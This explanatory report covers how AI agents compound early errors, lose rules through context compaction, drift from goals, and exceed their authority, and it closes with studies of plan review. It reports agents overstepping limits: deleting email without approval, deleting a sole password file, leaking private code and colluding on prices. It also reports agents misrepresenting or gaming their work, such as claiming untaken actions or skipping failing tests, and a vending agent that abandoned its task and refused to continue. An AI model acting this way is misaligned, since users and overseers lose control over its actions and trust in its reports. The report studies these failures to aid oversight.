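The first mistake does not always come so early. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues released as a benchmark, the median position of the first mistake was about step 14, and the median run length was 23 steps. In computer-use runs, it came at about step 7 of 24. An unwise assumption in a plan may count as the origin of a failure even if it was not a mistake given the evidence available at the time.

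### A model with three states

Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how errors and recovery combine. A run is clean if it contains no uncorrected error, contaminated if it contains one but can still be saved, and failed if it is past saving. At each step it moves between these states with fixed probabilities:

| State now | Clean next | Contaminated next | Failed next |
|---|---|---|---|
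| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here q is the chance of introducing an error, r the chance of recovering from it and b the chance that it ruins the run. If cₜ and xₜ are the probabilities that the run is clean or contaminated after t steps, then

cₜ₊₁ = (1 − q)cₜ + r xₜ

xₜ₊₁ = q cₜ + (1 − r − b)xₜ

The run starts clean, so c₀ = 1 and x₀ = 0. Its chance of not having failed by step t is cₜ + xₜ. With their illustrative values of q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, the equations give:

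| Recovery rate r | Clean after 20 steps | Not failed after 20 | Clean after 100 steps | Not failed after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 82% | 5% | 11% |
| 0.10 | 73% | 88% | 36% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 92% | 58% | 64% |
| 0.50 | 90% | 95% | 73% | 77% |

A contaminated run eventually recovers or fails, and the chance that it fails first is b / (b + r). Raising r from 0 to 0.25 lowers the share of errors that are eventually fatal from all of them to one in six. Without recovery, the agent would have to cut its error rate from 3% per step to about 0.6% to reach the same 64% survival over 100 steps.

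Over twenty steps, recovery affects whether the work is right more than whether the run fails. Without recovery (r = 0), 28% of runs reach step 20 contaminated but not failed, so the agent may deliver wrong work with no sign of trouble.

None of these values comes from data. If b were 0.05, the 72% recovery in software work would correspond to an r of roughly 0.13, and the 19% in computer use to roughly 0.01. The model also assumes that an error is as easy to find twenty steps later as it was at first, which is doubtful if the agent no longer looks at the file the error came from.

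### Why one mistake may lead to another

The jump from 3.0% to 40.4% does not prove that mistakes cause further mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong on nine out of ten tasks and 50% wrong on the tenth, which is much harder. Within each task, a mistake does not make later mistakes more likely, and all the runs are equally long. In the pooled data, 3.6% of the steps after a correct step would be wrong, compared with 43% of those after a wrong step. These figures are close to the real ones for software work.

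Comparing runs of the same task removes much of this problem. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis that made this comparison across repeated runs by the same model. After an agent made a tool call outside the usual sequence, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the sequence as well.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect directly with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, it was given a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Even so, the best model in this test, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

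Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To test whether the cause was the length of the record or the mistakes in it, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the largest models were still nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in larger models. This effect is called self-conditioning. It may happen because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a record full of errors makes another error more likely.

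The "thinking" versions of Qwen3, which reason before answering, were about as accurate after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Current agents usually reason before they act, so self-conditioning may explain less of their behaviour. But a turn counts as correct in this test if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total is wrong. After one mistake, a model can get every later turn right and still end with a wrong total, just as the invoice agent can carefully compare prices with the wrong list.

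Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, measured how the text of failed actions affects an agent in a simulated household. The agent, a small model called Qwen3 8B, succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failed actions, but only 6.7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages took up at least 40% of the record. Harder tasks could explain much of that gap, so the researchers paused runs a quarter or half of the way through, inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages, and let the agent continue from the same situation with the same number of actions left. For comparison, they inserted the same number of neutral turns of equal length.

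| Turns inserted | Loss from failed actions (quarter / halfway) | Loss from neutral text (quarter / halfway) | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 / 4.3 points | 0.9 / 2.3 points | 3.8 / 2.0 points |
| 2 | 5.7 / 6.0 points | 3.8 / 3.0 points | 1.9 / 3.0 points |
| 3 | 8.2 / 8.8 points | 5.6 / 5.9 points | 2.6 / 2.9 points |

The extra loss of 1.9 to 3.8 points is small compared with the raw gap of 33 points, and with three insertions most of the harm came from the added length. Removing two real failed turns raised success by 13.6 to 20 points, but it also shortened the record. The inserted actions changed nothing in the household, so the experiment measured only the effect of their text. In the invoice run, a mistake is harmful mostly because it leaves a wrong result in the worksheet for later steps to use.

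### Whether risk rises or falls during a run

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) measured accuracy over long runs of synthetic tasks, including one that required keeping several account balances up to date. Average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third. The first error came about a third of the way in, and agents rarely recovered from it. One wrong balance can make later balances wrong, so the drop may include errors carried over from earlier steps as well as new ones. The nine models tested, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small or old by late-2026 standards.

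When Mittal cut the agent's record down to recent turns and a carried-over state but kept the number of operations the same, success fell faster as tasks got longer. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, had found that removing history reduced self-conditioning in models that don't reason first. Their task, keeping a running total, requires little from the record except the last answer, whereas Mittal argues that a shortened record deprives the agent of earlier reasoning it still needs.

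Falling accuracy seems to contradict Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a note from February 2026. Ord gave up the hypothesis of a constant hazard rate because the Weibull reanalysis had found κ below 1 for every model. But Rahman and Mittal measured steps within runs, while METR's data mix easy and hard tasks. The pooled hazard rate can therefore fall even if the risk rises in every run, as in this invented example with 100 runs on hard tasks and 100 on easy ones:

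| Stage of the run | Failures on hard tasks | Failures on easy tasks | Combined failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 of 100 (50%) | 2 of 100 (2%) | 26% |
| Second | 30 of 50 (60%) | 3 of 98 (3%) | 22% |
| Third | 14 of 20 (70%) | 4 of 95 (4%) | 16% |

The combined rate falls because most of the hard runs have already failed by the third stage. The same selection can occur among runs of a single task. If agents that choose a poor approach fail early, most of the remaining runs will use a good approach, although no individual run has become safer.

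Mittal's own projections may show the same effect. With the reported average reliability of 0.61 per step, the formula pᴺ gives 2% success over eight steps and practically none over 100, but Mittal projects 42% and 24%. Averaging separate projections for each model and task could explain the higher figures, since the most reliable combinations would still succeed at 100 steps.

Measuring tasks in human time can also make the hazard rate appear to fall. Suppose a ten-minute task takes an agent 10 steps and a 100-minute task takes 25, with a 3% risk of failure at each step. The agent completes 74% of the short tasks and 47% of the long ones. Its risk per step is constant, but its hazard rate per minute of human work is a quarter as high on the long task. Human time isn't always a good guide to difficulty either. METR (2026) notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, a job's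 price did not correlate with a model's success, although price should roughly follow hours of work.

A falling hazard rate is therefore a poor reason to check an agent less closely towards the end of a run. A run's survival is good evidence that it is correct only if incorrect runs visibly fail. An invoice run that used the wrong price list reaches step 15 as smoothly as one that used the right list.

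### The wrong price list, step by step

The fault at step 6 affects the $1,000 paper order as follows:

| Step | What the agent does with the paper order | Whether it could catch the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Opens last year's list, which has the old price of $1,200 | Yes, by checking dates or comparing the two lists in the folder |
| 9 | Compares the invoice with the list and finds $1,200 on both | Only by questioning the list |
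| 10 | Sorts the invoice into the matches | Unlikely |
| 12–13 | Asks the manager nothing about this order | Only if the manager mentions new prices in another answer |
| 14 | Drafts a payment of $1,200 | Unlikely |
| 16 | Checks the draft against the invoice | No, because both have the old price |
| 18 | Enters $1,200 in the ledger | Unlikely |
| 20 | Reports the invoice as matched | Unlikely |

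Under Rahman and colleagues' labelling rule, one annotator might mark step 6, where the agent opened the file, because the current list was in the same folder. Another might treat opening the file as just reading and mark step 9, where the agent first relies on its contents. The later steps process a wrong figure accurately, so the final report looks correct.

In the three-state model, the run is contaminated from step 6 onwards. The agent takes ten steps between opening the list and submitting the drafts at step 17. If it had a 5% chance of finding the fault at each of them, it would find it in 40% of runs. With a 25% chance, it would find it in 94%. But the chances are not equal, because step 9 is the only one of these steps where the agent has to use the list. Thinking harder at the others would help little unless it led the agent back to the list.

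Correcting the first mistake may not fix the whole run. Wang and colleagues found a second, unrelated fault that also contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs. In the invoice run, an agent that went back and found the current list could have corrected the price of the paper, but the cleaning company's payment would still have been scheduled without approval.

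## How agents lose, misread or exceed their instructions

An agent can carry out every step competently and still depart from what the person wanted. It may have lost the instruction, it may be following one that was vague or has since changed, or it may understand the task and do more than anyone permitted. Any of these could explain the early payment at step 17 of the invoice run. The manager's ban on unapproved payments could have been lost from the agent's record, the agent could have thought the ban covered only disputed invoices, or it could have known about the ban and decided that a late fee was worse than breaking it. Each case would need a different remedy, even though the bank's log would look the same.

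### How compaction drops a rule

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the program around it has to shorten the record of a long run. This is called compaction, and it usually works as follows:

1. The program counts the tokens (word fragments) in the run so far.
2. When the count passes a set budget, the program selects the older part of the record.
3. It asks a language model to summarise that part. Some programs simply delete it.
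4. It puts the summary in place of the older part and leaves the latest turns as they were.
5. The agent chooses its next actions from the summary and the recent turns.

Suppose the manager banned unapproved payments in the first message of the invoice task, and the program compacts the record into a summary after step 13. A summary meant to keep the work moving would list the matched invoices, the manager's answers and the next job, drafting the payments. It may leave out the ban, which is old and hasn't affected any step yet. If it does, the agent reaches step 17 with a bill due tomorrow, a login that can pay it and no record of the ban.

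Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested how often this happens. An agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then did a long stretch of harmless work, and finally got a request that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect. If v(M, H) is the chance that model M breaks the rule given record H, r is the final request and C(H) is the compacted record, the effect of compaction is

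Δ = v(M, [C(H), r]) − v(M, [H, r])

| Model | No rule given | Rule in the full record | Rule, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

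Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent took the forbidden action. Two models took it more often after compaction than with no rule at all, but each figure comes from only 27 runs, so the difference could be chance.

Agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it. When the summary omitted it, they broke it 38% of the time, not far from the 47% for agents that had never been given a rule. Chen also ruled out length as the cause for GLM-5.1, which never broke the rule when working from a long, uncompacted record. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was put back.

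GLM-5.1's perfect score in the table came from its summaries. When it worked from summaries that DeepSeek had written, it broke the rule 53% of the time. Chen concludes that the summarising model drives the failure. The acting model matters too, since DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of runs when given DeepSeek's summaries, and Claude did so in 33%.

Compaction mostly made agents break ordinary rules specific to one office. It raised violations of a $100 spending limit by 43 percentage points and violations of a ban on outside email by 62 points. It had no effect on whether agents disclosed a customer's social security number, because models learn in training to refuse that. "Pay nothing until I approve it" is an office rule, and since paying a bill is normally helpful, training is unlikely to stop an agent that has lost the instruction.

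Chen deliberately used short summaries. Violations rose from 7% to 28% as the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15, so a single compaction with a generous limit may produce a violation rate well below the headline figure. But a long run may be compacted several times, and violations reached 78% after four rounds. Existing software was no safer. With the summariser in LangMem, a widely available memory tool, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70%.

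The position of the rule makes a large difference to compliance. Many programs never compact the system message, which holds the standing instructions that come before the conversation. Compliance did not fall when the rule was placed there, but it fell by 50 points when the same rule was in a user's message. In Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, the program keeps a separate copy of each rule and adds it back word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero, while agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Pinning works only for rules that somebody has stated, so it could preserve the ban on payments but not the manager's unspoken wish to use current prices.

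In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, described a case of this kind on X. Yue had told an email agent to suggest which messages to delete and wait for approval, but it began deleting messages without approval. By Yue's account, this had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which dropped the instruction to wait. A trial on a short task can't reveal a fault that appears only after compaction.

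### Goal drift

Agents have also strayed from instructions that were still in their record, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it with a simulated fund manager. The system message gave the agent a goal, such as maximising profit, and the agent traded shares over a series of quarters. As it traded, it received news stories and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as cutting carbon emissions, but none of them ordered it to switch goals. Each share served one goal or the other, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following.

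The drift score is the share of the budget invested in the right stocks without this pressure, minus the share invested in them under pressure. If the agent invests 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. When the system message simply stated the profit goal, the four models tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Drift fell sharply when the message also specified that profit was the only goal and that the agent should ignore emissions.

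A harder version told the agent to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted after 16 steps of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. After the switch, agents were generally better at buying the right shares than at selling the wrong ones they already held. A check that covered only new actions would therefore overstate how faithfully an agent followed its instructions.

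To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole temporary phase with one repeated token, keeping the original goal equally far back in the record. Drift mostly disappeared. When they replaced only the agent's own past responses with random text, drift grew with the number of replaced responses. They concluded that agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in the running-total task.

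Newer models resist the original pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the fund manager experiment and found essentially no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. They scored drift at each step as

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

where S is the money in shares that fit the goal, M the money in shares that don't, and T the total budget. A fully faithful portfolio scores 0 and a fully unfaithful one scores 1.

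They then gave newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps, and let them continue for ten more. Qwen3 235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal. The record came from a single run, so the experiment shows that drift can pass from one model to another but gives little evidence of how often it would. Any system that starts a task with a cheap model and hands it to a better one runs this risk.

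### Breakdowns in a vending business

Some agents fail because they misread their situation and then abandon the job. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine with $500 in cash and a daily fee of $2. The agent ordered stock by email, set prices and told a helper to fill the machine. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and the agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its record, plus any notes it looked up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who played once. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales.

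Many of the breakdowns started when the agent read a delivery date in an email, assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived, and got an error when it tried to stock them. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In Sonnet's worst run, the agent decided that the business had failed, announced its closure, tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime, and then refused to go on.

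Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents broke down when their memory filled up and old text began to drop out. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after that point, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's stopped 24 days before it. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because leaving out one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises the correlation to 0.81. The gaps in timing are stronger evidence that a full memory did not immediately cause breakdowns. An agent could still have gone wrong weeks later because it needed information that had dropped out of its memory.

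Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor test, which lasts a full simulated year and adds hostile suppliers. Recent models can keep a business going for that long. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covers a version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, and Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. These agents were still pursuing the goal of making money. But fixing prices with competitors is illegal in many countries, and an owner who asks for profit has not authorised it.

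### Instructions that are incomplete or change

Some apparent drift comes from a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction. In one version of the fund manager task, the system message did not specify that the budget included shares the agent already held. GPT-5 mini did not fully follow the goal in that version, but followed it fully and consistently once Menon and colleagues stated this requirement explicitly. Other models improved slightly or not at all.

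People also tend to give instructions in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into parts and revealed one per turn. Across six kinds of task, models scored on average 39% lower than when they received the full instructions at once. The models tended to guess at the missing parts, attempt a full answer too early and then rely too heavily on that answer.

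An agent that learns a detail late may have to undo work as well as revise an answer. If the manager mentions at step 13 that stationery prices fell last month, the agent has to go back to the price comparison at step 9. The ledger and the email to the supplier may already be wrong if the manager mentions it after step 19.

Instructions can also change partway through a task. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system message to cutting emissions, without announcing the change in the conversation. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, while Qwen3 235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched. This is a harsh test, since most people would announce a new goal, but software can also update a standing rule without notice.

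A model that follows the system message when a user's message contradicts it can still drift. Qwen3 followed the system message in such conflicts more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family, but it was among the models most prone to inherited drift.

### AuthorizationBench

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a benchmark called AuthorizationBench to measure how often agents overreach. They describe each task by a contract:

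A = (I, C, O)

Each task has an instruction, a list of outcomes that count as completing it, and a list of actions outside the agent's authority. The agent sees only the instruction. After the run, a language model reads what the agent did and judges completion and overreach separately. The agent completed the task if it achieved at least one of the listed outcomes, and it overreached if it took at least one of the listed actions. On a sample of 100 runs, a human annotator agreed with all the completion verdicts and 97 of the overreach verdicts.

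For the invoice task, C might require a draft payment or a question for every invoice, and O might contain "schedules a payment before the manager approves it". The benchmark would miss any overreach not included in O, such as an unauthorised edit to the company directory.

Zhang and colleagues turned 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority into test tasks. They then made 242 variations by changing the setting, pressure or level of harm, for a total of 286 tasks. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. The agent posts the user's private code there and then reports the correct fix. In every task, the agent can take the forbidden action but doesn't need to in order to finish. A simulated user answers questions and refuses improper requests, but does not volunteer warnings.

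Four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, attempted every task in three different agent programs. This produced 6,864 runs.

| | Stayed within authority | Overreached |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 5,118 (74.6%) | 1,209 (17.6%) |
| Did not complete it | 431 (6.3%) | 106 (1.5%) |

Agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. The rate was almost the same whether they completed the task (19.1%) or not (19.7%), so completion does not indicate whether an agent stayed within its authority. Across combinations of model, effort level and agent program, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's agent program.

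More reasoning barely changed the overall overreach rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Extra reasoning can help an agent notice a limit, but it may also help the agent justify crossing one.

Overreach was about as common in tasks where it caused direct harm (17.9%) as in tasks where it did not (20.8%), and the difference could be due to chance. Tasks without direct harm accounted for over a third of all overreach, so a benchmark that checks only for damage would miss many cases.

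In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious pressure. Ordinary pressures included a vague limit, a permitted route that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut, and a colleague without authority who made the action sound reasonable. Malicious pressures were planted commands and forged approvals. Developers train models to distrust planted commands, but an ordinary pressure such as a late fee looks like a good reason to pay a bill. The gap also depends on how persuasive the planted text was, and a more skilful attacker might reverse it.

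Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The gap remained after adjustment for the model, program, reasoning effort and subject area. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach, because agents may ask more often when the limit is easy to see.

The timing of the questions also complicates the comparison. In 214 of the 313 overreaching runs where the agent consulted the user, it first did so after it had already overreached. Excluding those runs leaves 2,034 runs with a question, of which 99 (4.9%) involved overreach. That figure makes asking look more effective than it is, because an agent that oversteps with its first action has no chance to ask beforehand. A real person might also be slow to answer, or approve a request without reading it.

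Overreach was concentrated in particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran each of 30 tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and program. In 24.3% of cases, an agent overreached at least once in its three attempts at a task. If each attempt had an independent 19.2% chance of overreach, the figure would be 47%. Success also clustered by task.

### Coding agents that do more than asked

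Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, studied the same problem in software work. They count an unauthorised action as overeager if it changes something or reads sensitive material. They built 500 scenarios and ran about 7,500 trials, having switched off the permission checks that can block such actions. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish and an old file with the only copy of the company's database password. Three of the four coding products they tested deleted that file.

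| Program | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM 4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The first three columns of figures give the share of runs with an overeager action. The program around the model affected this share more than the model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, which pauses to ask before continuing. The OpenHands rates exclude runs that timed out. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks.

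The rates are probably somewhat too high. A human reviewer checked 50 runs and rejected about a quarter of the cases that the scoring program flagged. All of these false alarms came from a single kind of scenario, which was among the most frequently flagged of the 24 kinds.

Stating the limits in the prompt helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In 76 paired scenarios, Qu and colleagues removed only the passage that listed what the user consented to. The overeager rate of Claude Code running GLM 4.6 rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. In the full set, where the wording, files and other features also varied, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points. The lower estimate is safer to rely on, because the smaller set was hand-picked and one model's rate there changed from 6.6% to 21.1% between two repetitions.

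A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), reports overeager behaviour in 19.51% of ordinary coding tasks over 10,000 runs, compared with an average of 10.8% in the earlier benchmark. *SNARE* generated its scenarios to bring out such behaviour, so the higher figure does not mean agents had become worse.

### What the rates say about everyday use

Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded their authority at a rate of 19.2%, but every task they used is based on a case in which an agent is known to have overreached, and contains a deliberate temptation. The rate therefore doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five everyday tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. If one everyday task in twenty had a comparable temptation, and agents never overreached otherwise, the everyday rate would be about 1%. Nobody has measured how common such temptations are.

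AuthorizationBench could also underestimate how often agents exceed their instructions on long tasks. Its runs ended after 35 turns or about five minutes. In a longer job, an agent may face several temptations to overstep and may lose its rules when its context is compacted.

User reports show which failures people encounter outside tests. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent departing from what its user expected. They sorted these into 23 categories in seven groups, a taxonomy called MANDATE.

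| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Runs on without making progress |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignores an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports an action it never took |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Works on things outside the task |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Gives in to the user against the evidence |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals private data |
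| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Skips a failing test so that the suite passes |

Ignored instructions made up 13.0% of the reports, and departures from an agreed plan another 11.5%. Work outside the task made up 7.5%, and consequential actions taken without asking made up 4.2%. Only 1.2% were complaints that the agent asked too often.

These are shares of complaints, and Mittal and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of how often each failure happens. They surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read short descriptions of five kinds of failure and said which they had encountered. The ranking of failures by how commonly users had encountered them had almost no correlation with the ranking on Reddit (0.03). For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had encountered it, but nobody in the survey had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure without prompting.

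The survey also found that people tended to expect the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and noticeability. Examples include bypassing a security control and taking a consequential step without asking. Changing the agent's instructions was the most common long-term remedy, making up 36% of those described by people who had experienced the failure. This offers little protection if the new rule is in a part of the record that the program later compacts.

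## Reviewing the plan before work begins

In some of the failed runs described earlier, the wrong assumption was already in the agent's plan. Plan review tries to catch such mistakes while they are still only text. It usually works as follows:

1. The agent asks about anything in the request that seems unclear.
2. It drafts a list of steps.
3. A person or a program checks the list against the goal, the conditions that must hold throughout and the permitted actions.
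4. The reviewer edits the list or asks the agent to revise it, then checks the new version.
5. The reviewer accepts a final version and the agent starts work.
6. A person or a program compares the agent's actions with the accepted plan.

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, follows most of this procedure. It shows the plan as an editable list and does nothing until the user accepts it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Magentic-UI* that it is much easier to settle a misunderstanding before the work than after it, and that users often know things the agent doesn't. For example, an agent asked to buy a laptop charger might plan to search Amazon, while the user knows that only the manufacturer's site officially sells it.

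### What a plan shows and what it leaves open

For the invoice task, an agent might submit this plan:

| Line in the plan | What the manager can see | What the line leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Collect last month's invoices from the accounts mailbox | The agent will read the mailbox | Whether some invoices went elsewhere |
| Compare each invoice with its order and the price list | The agent will check prices | Which price list it will open |
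| Ask the manager about mismatches | Questions come before payments | How big a difference counts as a mismatch |
| Draft the payments and schedule any that are due within two days | The agent intends to pay without approval | Which suppliers it will pay |
| Update the ledger and write to the suppliers | Emails will leave the company | What the emails will say |

The fourth line breaks the manager's rule, and the manager can prevent the early payment by deleting half a sentence. But this works only if the agent already intends to schedule payments when it writes the plan. In the original example, the agent may not have learned that the cleaning bill was due the next day until it read the invoice. Its plan would then have been just to submit the drafts for approval, and the manager would have found nothing wrong with it. The accepted plan would still have been useful at step 17, because scheduling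 a payment would have been a departure from it.

The second line looks fine whichever price list the agent uses. The agent may not know there are two lists until it opens the shared folder. One remedy is to let it gather information before it writes the plan, as Magentic-UI does by allowing web searches during planning. The first six steps of the invoice task change nothing outside the agent's own files, so the agent could do them first and then name the exact price list in its plan. The manager would still have to notice that the date was wrong.

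### Whether people notice a faulty plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 paid online participants. Each worked through six simulated everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three had flaws. About half the participants could edit the plans and the rest could not. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

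The table shows how many of the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans trusted each plan. The last column covers the 63 of them who also had no say in how the agent carried out the plan.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 95% |
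| Book flights | Correct | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones, so their trust did not indicate whether a plan was sound. Trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake, since the credit card plan usually worked anyway. The currency plan is the clearest example of misplaced trust, because 84% of people trusted it and it never worked.

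That plan put two transactions in one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained, so it skipped one of them. An office manager reviewing a plan has the same difficulty, because a step that looks sensible in writing may not lead to the right actions.

In the Japan trip task, by contrast, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request when it carried out the second step. This resembles the price list fault, where the plan is correct but doesn't mention the choice that the agent gets wrong. Across the study, 235 of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan (33%) still ended in a wrong result.

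Letting people edit the plans did not help overall. It raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it made all three correct plans worse on average. Success on the alarm task fell from about 92% to 79%. People who edited plans also reported more mental effort and frustration, and less confidence in the plans.

GPT-3.5 is very old, and a current model would make far fewer of these mistakes, but that doesn't make people better at spotting the ones that remain. But the participants earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result, and a manager checking real payments might read more carefully.

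Microsoft's own study of Magentic-UI was smaller and did not measure whether people caught errors. Twelve people each ran three web tasks at the same time. Seven edited plans, mostly to add personal preferences, and several complained that the plans were wordy or packed too much into one step. One participant noticed during the run that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site, but decided to trust it.

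Mozannar and colleagues also tested the system with a language model playing the user. Task completion rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when the simulated user had extra information, including a human-written plan for each task. The gain can't be credited to plan review alone, because this user could also help the agent when it got stuck and supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks.

For *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people at an industry research lab to repair plans that might contain mistakes. The participants expected errors and looked for them. Ten preferred to inspect and clean up a plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to guide their edits. The sessions lasted between 70 minutes and nearly three hours, and as participants grew tired, they began to accept plausible results without checking them.

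The same researchers tested what happens when a model revises a plan on request, using 1,150 deliberately broken plans. When the model rewrote the whole plan, it altered up to 2.7% of the steps it hadn't been asked to change, depending on the kind of edit. Rewriting only the selected part left the other steps alone, but for most kinds of edit the resulting plan was structurally less similar to the correct one. On a set of maths problems, 84% of the fully rewritten plans gave the right answer, compared with 55% of the partly rewritten ones. A full rewrite is therefore usually better, provided the reviewer sees every line that changed. Otherwise the manager could ask for a different ledger entry and miss a new line about payments.

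A plan can list the agent's assumptions, such as "the price list in the shared folder is current", to help reviewers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. They were reviewing work that an agent had already done. So were the 36 programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), who were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. Reviewers of a plan have even less to go on, because there are no results to check yet.

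### What a 39% rejection rate means

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Users who approved plans by reflex would not reject so many, so they probably read plans more closely than permission requests.

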